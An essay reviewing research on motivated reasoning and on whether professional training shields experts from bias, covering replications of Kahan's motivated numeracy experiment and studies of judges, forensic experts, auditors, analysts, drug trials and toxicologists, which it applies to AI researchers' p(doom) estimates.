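Kahan had already found something similar with verbal evidence in a 2013 paper. The people who scored highest on a test of cognitive reflection were the most likely to accept or reject evidence according to their politics. Liberals and conservatives scored about equally well, so the result was not due to one side being less thoughtful.

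Kahan's explanation is identity-protective cognition. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about gun control changes no law and suffers no extra crime as a result, but one who disagrees with their friends about it may lose those friends. So each person benefits from using whatever reasoning skill they have to keep agreeing with their group, even though everyone would be better off if people followed the evidence. But Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions come to signal group membership, and Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

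### Repeating the experiment

A repeat of the experiment can confirm that people are biased without confirming that clever people are more biased. The table below uses made-up figures for how often people read the data correctly.

| Effect of ability on bias | Less able: unwelcome / welcome answer | More able: unwelcome / welcome answer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it worse | 30% / 45% | 40% / 75% |
| Makes no difference | 30% / 45% | 55% / 70% |
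| Reduces it | 30% / 45% | 68% / 72% |

In all three rows the more able people are more accurate, even when the answer is unwelcome. The gap is 15 points among the less able in each row, and 35, 15 and 4 points among the more able. A listener who wants the best available estimate should therefore prefer the more able person in every row, but greater ability reduces the influence of the forecaster's preferences only in the last.

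Early replications seemed to support the original result. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists several successful ones, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian one on climate change with 504. Its own experiment gave 746 people, mostly British, the skin-cream problem and a new one on whether stricter immigration rules reduce radicalisation. They answered correctly only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because mental shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

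Connor's team, like Kahan's, found that people interpreted the political data in line with their politics. They found no sign that this effect increased with numeracy, but their test for an increase was fairly weak because they ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants. They had also asked everyone to research the topic for ten minutes beforehand, and had no comparison group that skipped this step.

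Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this result a success. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, by which they mean the bias itself. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the same experiment as a failure because they use the term to mean an increase in that bias with numeracy. Counting successful and failed replications is therefore not much use here. Researchers also disagree about a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), which Stagnaro and colleagues class as mixed and others describe as a failure.

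A much smaller experiment by Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, tested 76 students at Brown University and used 55 of them in the main analysis. It also found bias that did not grow with numeracy. Mark Brandt, a psychologist writing on the website of Kahan's research group, objected that this barely counts as a replication. The sample was too small to compare more and less numerate people, only 1% of the students were conservative, and each student answered several problems instead of one. These are good objections, and Ballarini and Sloman acknowledge that their sample was small.

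Their experiment's more interesting result came when students saw the competing interpretations spelled out before answering. Among the more numerate, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems fell from 25 points to 3, and overall accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. They could apparently recognise the right method when shown it, but had not looked for it when the shortcut gave a welcome answer. The gap also fell among the less numerate, from 26 points to 11, but their accuracy dropped to 13%, which left little room for a gap. About a third of the more numerate students who saw the interpretations suspected that the experiment was about something like bias, so some may simply have been on their guard.

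Kahan and Peters had argued that failed replications might reflect small or unrepresentative samples. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They kept the numbers from the original study and assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

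The bias appeared again, with people 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (slopes of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger among less numerate people (19 points) than among more numerate people (2 points). This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between those gaps could have been chance. Only the taxation result looked at all like the original, and that could have been chance too.

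### Worse, or no better?

The results fit the middle row of the made-up table best. The bias appears in most of the replications, but it does not increase with ability in the largest and most representative independent test. The claim that intelligence makes people more biased is therefore too strong, at least as a general rule, though the idea that it protects them from bias also has little support.

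Other recent results are less clear. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023), the researchers estimated a 92% probability that partisan bias grows with cognitive reflection. This fell short of the 95% threshold they had set in advance, so they reported no reliable evidence for the effect. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), more numerate people were more even-handed in judging two invented studies with opposite results. But the test of whether numeracy weakened the influence of people's own climate attitudes was inconclusive, and a small effect in either direction is still possible.

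Some of the best recent support for the view that cleverness makes rationalisation worse comes from research on feelings about political opponents. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024) analysed two surveys of 9,035 Americans in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* and found that people with higher cognitive ability were more hostile to groups on the other side and more favourable to their own. That could matter in a field with rival camps, but people who dislike their opponents can still interpret data correctly.

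The bias doesn't appear on every political topic, either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and co-authors used similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all bitterly political in the United States. Among 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic. It isn't clear why party should matter for handguns but not for hydroxychloroquine, so we can't assume that a heated topic is enough to produce the bias.

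These participants also differ greatly from AI researchers. They averaged 3.7 out of 9 on Kahan's numeracy test, and most people who train neural networks would presumably get nearly everything right. The experiments mostly compare people who struggle with percentages to people who don't. They also didn't test professionals on their own subject, which Kahan and others later did with judges.

### When the same evidence should look different

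Some of the apparent bias might not be motivated. Suppose two people hear about a study which concludes that a handgun ban raised crime. Each thinks the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. If it is sound, its conclusion has a 90% chance of being right, and if it is worthless, a 50% chance. Before hearing of the study, one person was 90% sure that bans reduce crime, and the other was 90% sure that they raise it. By the rules of probability, the first should now think the study has a 26% chance of being sound, and the second should think it has a 62% chance.

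Neither person in this example has a motive to reach a particular conclusion. A surprising result is more likely to come from a bad study, just as a thermometer that reads 45°C in a London winter is probably broken. Although the two disagree sharply about the study's quality, both become more inclined to think that bans raise crime. The first goes from 10% to 21% and the second from 90% to about 95%.

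Earlier beliefs can also affect results in the numeracy experiments. They don't change what a table shows, but they can change how hard people check it. Someone who honestly expects bans to reduce crime, and whose first glance at the table suggests the opposite, has good reason to suspect a mistake and look again, and will find it if they are numerate. Someone whose first glance confirms what they expected has less reason to look again. Prior expectations and numeracy could therefore produce Kahan's whole pattern, including its growth with ability, even if nobody cared about fitting in.

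Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this objection in a 2021 paper. As Stagnaro and colleagues summarise it, people who score higher on reasoning tests may defer more to their prior beliefs about the topic rather than to their political identity. The two are hard to separate because they usually go together, and an experimenter can randomly assign the column headings but not a participant's party or what its members have spent years reading.

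Expectations may have affected answers in the original study. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that crime had gone up than when it showed that crime had gone down. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban to fail. If they were right, expectation alone shifted these people's answers about as much as politics shifted the answers of less numerate people.

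Tappin and Rand then worked with Stagnaro on the 2023 replication, which measured both political identity and prior beliefs. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief. Allowing for this reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is decent evidence that identity has its own effect, and it came from two of the people who had raised the objection. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may reflect prior beliefs that the questions missed.

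*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024), a philosophical critique, goes further and argues that the process Kahan describes involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. If so, the experiment would offer weaker support for identity-protective cognition. The argument has some merit, since the partisans who did the extra arithmetic did it properly and got the right answer. But it depends on treating each piece of reasoning separately, and the bias lies in when people choose to do the extra arithmetic.

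The prior-beliefs objection matters a great deal for AI risk. A worried researcher and a sceptical one who read the same new safety evaluation would probably disagree about its quality even if both were perfectly impartial, because they began with different estimates of the risk. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show, on its own, that funding or group loyalty has influenced either of them, though each may be tempted to explain the other's reaction that way. The enormous spread in AI researchers' answers about extinction is not enough to show motivated reasoning either.

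### Myside bias and the bias blind spot

Psychologists use the term *myside bias* for the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test ideas in a way that favours what one already believes. For example, someone asked for the arguments on a question might list six for their own side and two for the other. The term covers the effects of both motives and prior beliefs, which makes myside bias easier to measure than motivated reasoning but less informative about the cause. The bias also occurs outside politics. The NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, lists in its *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* (2025) an experiment in which 504 British people rated news messages and favoured congenial ones on both political and non-political topics.

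Cognitive ability helps with many other kinds of reasoning. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect) between general intelligence and a common factor behind several rationality tests. Myside bias looks like an exception. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported in 2013 that the size of the bias was uncorrelated with measures of cognitive ability, according to Ballarini and Sloman.

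Earlier work by Stanovich and West found that more able people avoided bias when the experiment made it obvious that they should, for instance by showing the same person both versions of a problem. When nothing alerted them, they did no better than less able people. The numerate Brown students behaved in much the same way. Intelligent people can apparently set their own opinions aside when prompted, but their intelligence doesn't seem to help them recognise when they should.

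An open-minded attitude may not help much either. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) predicted less myside bias among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a questionnaire measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. It found slightly more bias among them, although the link disappeared after controlling for political party. Intellectual humility was associated with less bias after the same adjustment, but the correlation was weak and the analysis was not planned in advance.

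People are also poor judges of their own bias. They tend to think that biases affect other people more than themselves, which is called the *bias blind spot*. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that, for a range of well-known thinking errors, more able people had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. Able people may be partly right to think they are less biased, since they make fewer mistakes on many reasoning tests. That belief is much harder to justify for myside bias, where ability seems to give little or no protection.

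An AI researcher who says that their shares, donors or friends have no influence on their p(doom) may be honest and very intelligent, but their assurance is still weak evidence. Admitting bias doesn't remove it either. In the 2012 experiments, people who had no bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

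## Experiments on whether professional training protects

Intelligence seems to give people little protection from motivated reasoning, but specialists also have years of practice at one kind of problem. In several experiments, researchers have tested whether that practice helps. They gave professionals a problem from their own field and varied a detail that should not have affected the answer.

### Judges and the water containers

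The best evidence that training protects comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* They gave two legal puzzles to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In the first, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve near the Mexican border, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". The puzzle came in two versions that differed only in who had left the containers, which has no bearing on whether they are litter. Half the participants read that the group was helping migrants who were crossing illegally, and the rest read that it was building a border fence to keep migrants out and would drink the water on the job.

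In the second puzzle, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, warning it that a job applicant was secretly on the other side of the abortion dispute. The officer hadn't known the leak was illegal, and it was unclear whether the law covered people who didn't know. In one version the centre provided information on abortion services, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives.

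Each participant saw only one version of each puzzle and answered a few questions about their values at the end. Among members of the public with hierarchical and individualistic values, 77% ruled against the people helping migrants but only 41% against the fence builders. Among those with egalitarian and communal values, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over both puzzles.

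| Group | Estimated effect of values | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | ± 6 |
| Law students | 12 points | ± 14 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | ± 14 |
| Judges | −5 points | ± 12 |

The judges' negative figure means they leaned slightly against their own values, by an amount that could easily be chance. Most judges and lawyers also concluded that the containers weren't litter and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read.

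The margins of error don't rule out a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their results for judges were twenty times more likely with no bias than with a 10-point bias, but less than three times more likely with no bias than with a 5-point bias. For lawyers, the results fitted no bias and a 5-point bias equally well. The estimate for students is too uncertain to show whether they were unbiased or as biased as the public, though the best guess is that they were about half as biased. The evidence for protection is therefore strong for judges and decent for lawyers, but it gives little indication of when in a legal career protection begins.

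Judges also tend to do well on tests of cognitive reflection. An earlier sample of about 250 state judges averaged 1.23, compared with roughly 0.65 for the general public. If cognitive reflection made people better at defending their group's beliefs, judges should have divided more sharply than the public did.

### Where the protection stops

Kahan and his co-authors attribute the result to pattern recognition. A chess master sees at a glance that a position resembles others that turned out well, and a doctor needs a few plausible diseases in mind before she knows which tests to order. Howard Margolis, who wrote about how experts judge risks, thought much professional skill works this way, and the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called the lawyer's version "situation sense". A judge who reads about the water containers notices the features that matter in a case about litter. Her attention is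 on those features, so she doesn't have to suppress her feelings about immigration.

If this is right, training should protect experts only on the kinds of cases they are familiar with. The participants also rated the risks of things like global warming and legal marijuana, and on these questions the judges and lawyers divided by their values much as the public did.

The evidence on climate change is weaker because the researchers could only compare people's opinions with their values, whereas they randomly varied the facts of the legal puzzles. Judges with different values may have read different things about the climate for years, so they could disagree without any of them reasoning badly. But it would still be a mistake to trust a judge's opinion on climate change because she is fair in court.

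Professional training may protect against bias on only some questions, even within the professional's own field. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci tested how judges treated research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Judges' own attitudes didn't affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did predict whether they would treat it as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan's team replies that the constitutional question legitimately calls for moral judgement. That seems fair, but it means that judges converge mainly on questions they can settle with their shared method.

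Kahan and his co-authors suspect that climate scientists and other risk experts have similar protection on their own subjects, but accept that a direct test would be better evidence. An experiment described in a Cultural Cognition Project blog post suggests otherwise. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler asked scientists who had publicly defended or attacked parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, to judge the methods of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception. Half of them read that it had found evidence for such powers, and half that it had not. The scientists tended to rate the methods more highly when they agreed with the result, and this tendency was much stronger among the sceptics than among the believers.

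Prior beliefs could explain some of this without motivated reasoning, and the sceptics may have started out more confident in theirs. But these scientists were working within their own subject, and their training didn't lead them to agree. They had also spent years trying to persuade the public of one answer, whereas Kahan's judges had no comparable professional stake in whether water containers count as litter.

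### Forensic experts who thought they had a client

American courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, and one side in the case usually hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 of these experts to score the same set of offender files. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a side, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

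The researchers took care to make the job look real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts received two days of free training in the two scoring tools. They returned some weeks later to do the work for $400, and met a supposed lawyer for their side who hinted at more paid work in future. The lawyer's other remarks were fairly mild, and a defence lawyer might say, for example, that not every sex offender is a high risk.

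One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, requires much judgement about an offender's personality. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than defence experts did. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous, so a six-point difference can matter a great deal to the offender.

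The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. Experience made no difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. When the researchers later sent them their scores, the experts tended to think that other people were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, for instance, and older experts suspected younger ones.

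In real trials the gap seems to be about twice as large. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports average scores of around 24 from prosecution experts and 18 from defence experts who assessed the same people. Selection could account for some of the difference. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Lawyers also look for experts who are likely to agree with them. But real cases may also involve larger fees and longer relationships with clients, so we can't attribute three points to selection and three to bias.

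These experts can be useful despite their bias. The Palo Alto article also describes a study in which licensed clinicians' checklist scores were less consistent than those of trained graduate students but predicted future violence better. The clinicians had interviewed the offenders, while the students had only read their files, so experience may not explain the clinicians' better predictions.

Later experiments on expert witnesses have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to assess an allegation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation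 than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. More than half of the participants were still students, and each received a voucher worth only a few euros, so this was a much weaker test than Murrie's.

Otzipka and Volbert also taught half of the participants a structured method. The researchers supplied three competing explanations of the allegation, and these participants picked out the relevant evidence and marked whether each piece was consistent with each explanation. The method had no significant effect on the bias.

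### Auditors, and advocates who believe themselves

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

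The eight-point effect is modest and only just statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the researchers reported that difference as not significant. But the experiment had no actual client or fee, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. A real client could apply much more pressure, though a real auditor also has to worry about lawsuits.

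The auditors might have known they were slanting their judgements towards the client. To test whether people believe their own slanted judgements, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with volunteers who weren't professionals. In one, 112 people acted as buyers, sellers or their agents in the sale of an invented company. The agents first gave a public valuation, which they had reason to slant towards their own side. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of neutral experts. The private valuations were still biased towards the agent's side. If the agents had known how much they were slanting their valuations, they could have corrected for it and earned the bonus.

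This matches an earlier argument about professionals. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and that most professionals don't notice and sincerely think outsiders exaggerate the problem. The paper calls this "moral seduction". Tetlock is the psychologist who scores experts' forecasts.

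The agents' experience is relevant to anyone who argues about AI for a living. Someone whose job is to tell the public that AI could kill everyone, or that their company has the danger under control, may answer a survey about their private p(doom) honestly and still give a number shaped by the job. Anonymity would remove the pressure to please an audience, but it wouldn't remove a belief they had already talked themselves into.

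### What the judges had that the others lacked

Money can't be the whole explanation, because philosophers showed bias in experiments where they had no money at stake. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people moral puzzles, such as whether to kill one person to save five. The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as anyone else's. In a follow-up published in 2015, order affected philosophers just as much when they claimed expertise on the puzzle or when the researchers made them pause and reflect. Nobody gains from reading one puzzle before another, so this bias isn't motivated, but it shows that years of careful argument about a subject can leave someone open to an influence they would reject if they noticed it.

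The judges seem to differ from the rest in four ways: they get feedback fairly quickly, use a method their profession agrees on, answer a narrow question, and are not paid by any side. The last row of the table applies these conditions to people who state a p(doom).

| Who | Quick feedback | Agreed method | Narrow question | No paying side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | From colleagues and higher courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of bias |
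| Forensic experts | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | Clear bias |
| Auditors | Sometimes | Only up to a point | Yes | No | Modest bias |
| Philosophers | No | No | Yes | Yes | As swayed by order as others |
| P(doom) forecasters | No | No | No | Often not | Untested |

With so few studies, this is only a plausible reading. The professions differ in many other ways, and any of the four conditions might matter much less than it appears to. The best evidence for one of them comes from Murrie's experiment, where the same experts showed less bias on the tool that left less to their judgement. Otzipka and Volbert similarly mention an experiment in which expert witnesses favoured their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

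The experiments also differed in what they tested. Kahan's tested whether judges could resist their political values, and Murrie's tested whether forensic experts could resist favouring a client. Neither experiment tested both. Training could therefore protect people well against political bias and poorly against pressure from an employer, in which case the two results don't conflict. An AI researcher may have to resist both kinds of pressure.

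The judges' results also don't show that professional training makes forecasts more accurate. The judges agreed with each other whatever their values, which is good evidence of impartiality, but ambiguous laws have no independent right answer against which to check their decisions. Members of a profession can also agree because they all learned the same mistake, and in a forecast that mistake would reduce accuracy.

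### Is forecasting AI risk a trained task?

A p(doom) meets almost none of the conditions under which professional training protects judgement. Feedback from events will come too late to be useful, no profession has a standard method for making the estimate, and many of the people who give these estimates work for AI companies or campaigning organisations. In Kahan's account, professional judgement also depends on recognising similarities to past cases, and there are no past AI takeovers.

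The strongest reply is that AI experts make many judgements besides p(doom), and some of them look a lot like trained tasks. A researcher can forecast next year's score on a standard test of AI ability, or how much computing power the next large model will need. These forecasts can start from published measurements and be checked within months. People who train AI systems also regularly test their hunches, and find out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked. This experience probably gives them at least some of the trained judgement about technical problems that judges have about statutes.

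This reply gives a good reason not to dismiss everything an AI expert forecasts, but how much it supports a p(doom) estimate depends on how much of the estimate rests on judgments the expert was trained to make. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date, a 25% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 10%. Suppose also that training protects only the first number. If a wish to sound the alarm raises the other two to 35% and 70%, the result is almost 20%. If a wish to reassure lowers them to 15% and 30%, it is less than 4%.

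By comparison, the part of the estimate that forecasters have practice with makes little difference here. Changing the first number from 70% to 90% only raises the result from about 9% to about 11%. Skill at judging trends would improve p(doom) more for someone who mainly doubted that powerful AI would arrive at all. Forecasters who already agree that it is coming soon disagree almost entirely about the parts that nobody has practice with.

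## Records of experts with money or reputation at stake

The experiments with forensic experts and auditors took at most a few days of their time. Careers last decades, and researchers can study how they influence experts' opinions by comparing what working experts say with who pays them or what happens to them next. But nobody assigned these experts to their jobs at random, so anyone who attributes a difference in their opinions to money or reputation has to rule out other causes.

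### Economists in search of publicity

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, an American newsletter, collected economic forecasts from dozens of firms each month. It didn't pay them, but it honoured the year's most accurate forecaster at a dinner. Reporters had little reason to name the least accurate forecaster, but the winner's publicity could be worth more than an advertisement. When President Clinton nominated the economist Lawrence Meyer to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice ranked first.

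Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether economists who need publicity make bolder forecasts, as the models of a shared prize predict. They took 1,197 forecasts of the next year's economic growth from the newsletter's December issues of 1976 to 1995 and sorted the 129 forecasting firms by type. Industrial corporations such as Ford want forecasts mainly for their own planning, while independent consultants need potential clients to notice theirs. On average, the independent forecasters were 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus and the corporations' economists 0.37, a big difference when the economy typically grows by about 3% a year.

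The independent forecasters strayed further from the consensus, both above and below it. The type of firm explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% once forecasts above and below it could cancel out. Averaging the forecasts therefore worked very well. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first ten years, but none of those four did so again in the next nine.

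The boldness could have causes other than publicity. The economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann had suggested that forecasters stray from the consensus because they are sincerely overconfident. Selection could also contribute, since people who hold unusual views with great confidence are more likely to start a consultancy than to join Ford's planning department, and small firms may have worse information. The independent forecasters made the largest errors, which fits all of these explanations. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour "necessarily indirect", which seems right.

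They also mention a variant called the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. In their own model, a bold forecaster has to be right occasionally to profit. Under the Rolodex hypothesis, a forecaster only has to be consistently extreme, because a journalist who wants a pessimist then knows whom to call. This version fits p(doom) forecasts better, since no one would be left to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction.

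Economists' forecasts can also be biased in a consistent direction. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts tended towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer, but he couldn't tell whether this was wishful thinking or deliberate. Importers and exporters benefit from opposite movements in the yen, so comparing their forecasts exposes the bias. Laster and colleagues found no such bias in the growth forecasts, but they point out that the industries they compared didn't divide neatly into those that gain more from growth and those that gain less. If every firm hopes for growth, all their forecasts could be too high, and comparing them wouldn't show it. Comparing AI experts only with one another could likewise miss a bias they all share.

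### Analysts who gained from optimism

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and many work for brokerage houses that also want business from those companies. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no salary data, so they counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious houses as a career step up and a move out of that group as a step down.

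Analysts' careers tended to go better if they were accurate, but also if they were optimistic. The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62% more likely than the rest to move down, and the most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up. Hong and Kubik measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was higher than the average of other analysts covering the same company. After they allowed for accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Few analysts moved up at all, so the 90% increase was from a yearly chance of a little under 3% to about 5%.

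The rewards changed with the employer's interests. Accuracy seemed to matter less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had sold to the public, though both results were only borderline significant. Accuracy also mattered less in the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. Up to 1995, being in the least accurate tenth added about 8 percentage points to an analyst's yearly chance of moving down, and after that it added fewer than 5. Hong and Kubik retell a story from the financial press in which Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, who used traditional methods to value technology companies, and hired Henry Blodget, a former reporter who was happy to go along with managers' projections. Even after the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him the highly coveted assignment of covering Microsoft.

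These records show what the industry rewarded, but not that anyone became more optimistic to get the reward. If the best brokerages hired people who were already optimistic, their forecasts would be too optimistic even if every analyst was sincere. Analysts may also have wanted access to information. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts bias their forecasts to please company managers, who then give them better access to private information, whether or not the analyst's employer does investment banking. If so, the analysts with the most biased forecasts may also be among the best informed. An outside AI researcher who needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model could face a similar temptation.

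In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might one day hire them. For a possible future employer, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, and a low final forecast is easy for the bank to beat. The same analysts showed no such pattern for banks unlikely to hire them, so a cheerful temperament can't explain it. Better knowledge of possible employers doesn't obviously explain it either, because that shouldn't push the first forecast up and the last one down. Analysts with the stronger bias were also more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

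Averaging solved this problem for the economists but not for the stock analysts, whose consensus tended to be above actual earnings, presumably because many of them faced the same pressure to forecast high. Whether averaging AI experts' forecasts helps depends on which group they resemble more.

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. This is consistent with the reward for optimism, because Hong and Kubik's measure counted how often an analyst's forecasts were above the consensus, not how far above. An inexperienced analyst might therefore have the best career prospects by usually forecasting slightly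 above the consensus.

### Who paid for the drug trial

Medicine has a very large body of evidence on whether funding affects what experts report. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Cochrane is an organisation that pools medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

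Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 17% to 37%. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The results on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

Lundh and his co-authors found that standard faults, such as letting researchers predict which patient would get which treatment, were no more common in sponsored studies than in others. Sponsored studies more often reported proper blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

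A sponsor can influence a study before anyone collects data. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions the framing of the question and the design of the study as ways to do this. A company might compare its new drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, which could make the drug look better than it should even if every measurement were accurate. AI companies choose many of the safety tests for their own models, and a reader who checks only whether they ran a test properly would miss this kind of bias.

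Some of the gap in results could also have a fairly innocent explanation, which is that companies test better products. Large trials are expensive, and a company can use private results from earlier work to choose products that will probably succeed. A university may be more willing to test a product that is less likely to succeed. That doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials fit their results less well. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review grades the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

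The gap hasn't obviously gone away. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

### Toxicologists and their employers

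Toxicologists are a closer comparison to AI experts than economists are, because their job is to judge how dangerous something is. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. (Neil published the full study in 1992 under the name Kraus.) Members in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later put many of the same questions to 150 Canadian toxicologists.

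One question was whether a chemical is reasonably sure to cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it causes cancer in animals. Another, which didn't mention any study's findings, was whether animals' reactions to chemicals reliably predict humans' reactions. The table shows how many agreed.

| Employer | Animal cancer means human cancer (US) | Animal cancer means human cancer (Canada) | Animals predict humans in general (Canada) |
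|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 42% | 68% |
| Universities | 49% | 58% | 72% |
| Government | 53% | 56% | 68% |

Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests about as much as other toxicologists did, but they had less trust in tests that found cancer. In the American survey, industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests generally, but again less in tests that found cancer. This looks a lot like motivated reasoning, since only the unwelcome result was different, not the method.

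But there are legitimate reasons to treat the two results differently. Researchers often give animals enormous doses, so finding no harm is reassuring, while finding harm may not be very informative about ordinary exposure. Trust also fell among university and government toxicologists in Canada when a test found cancer, by 12 or 13 percentage points. It fell by 26 points among industry toxicologists, so a shared scientific doubt could account for about half of their drop. Among the Canadian public, agreement instead rose from 60% to 82%.

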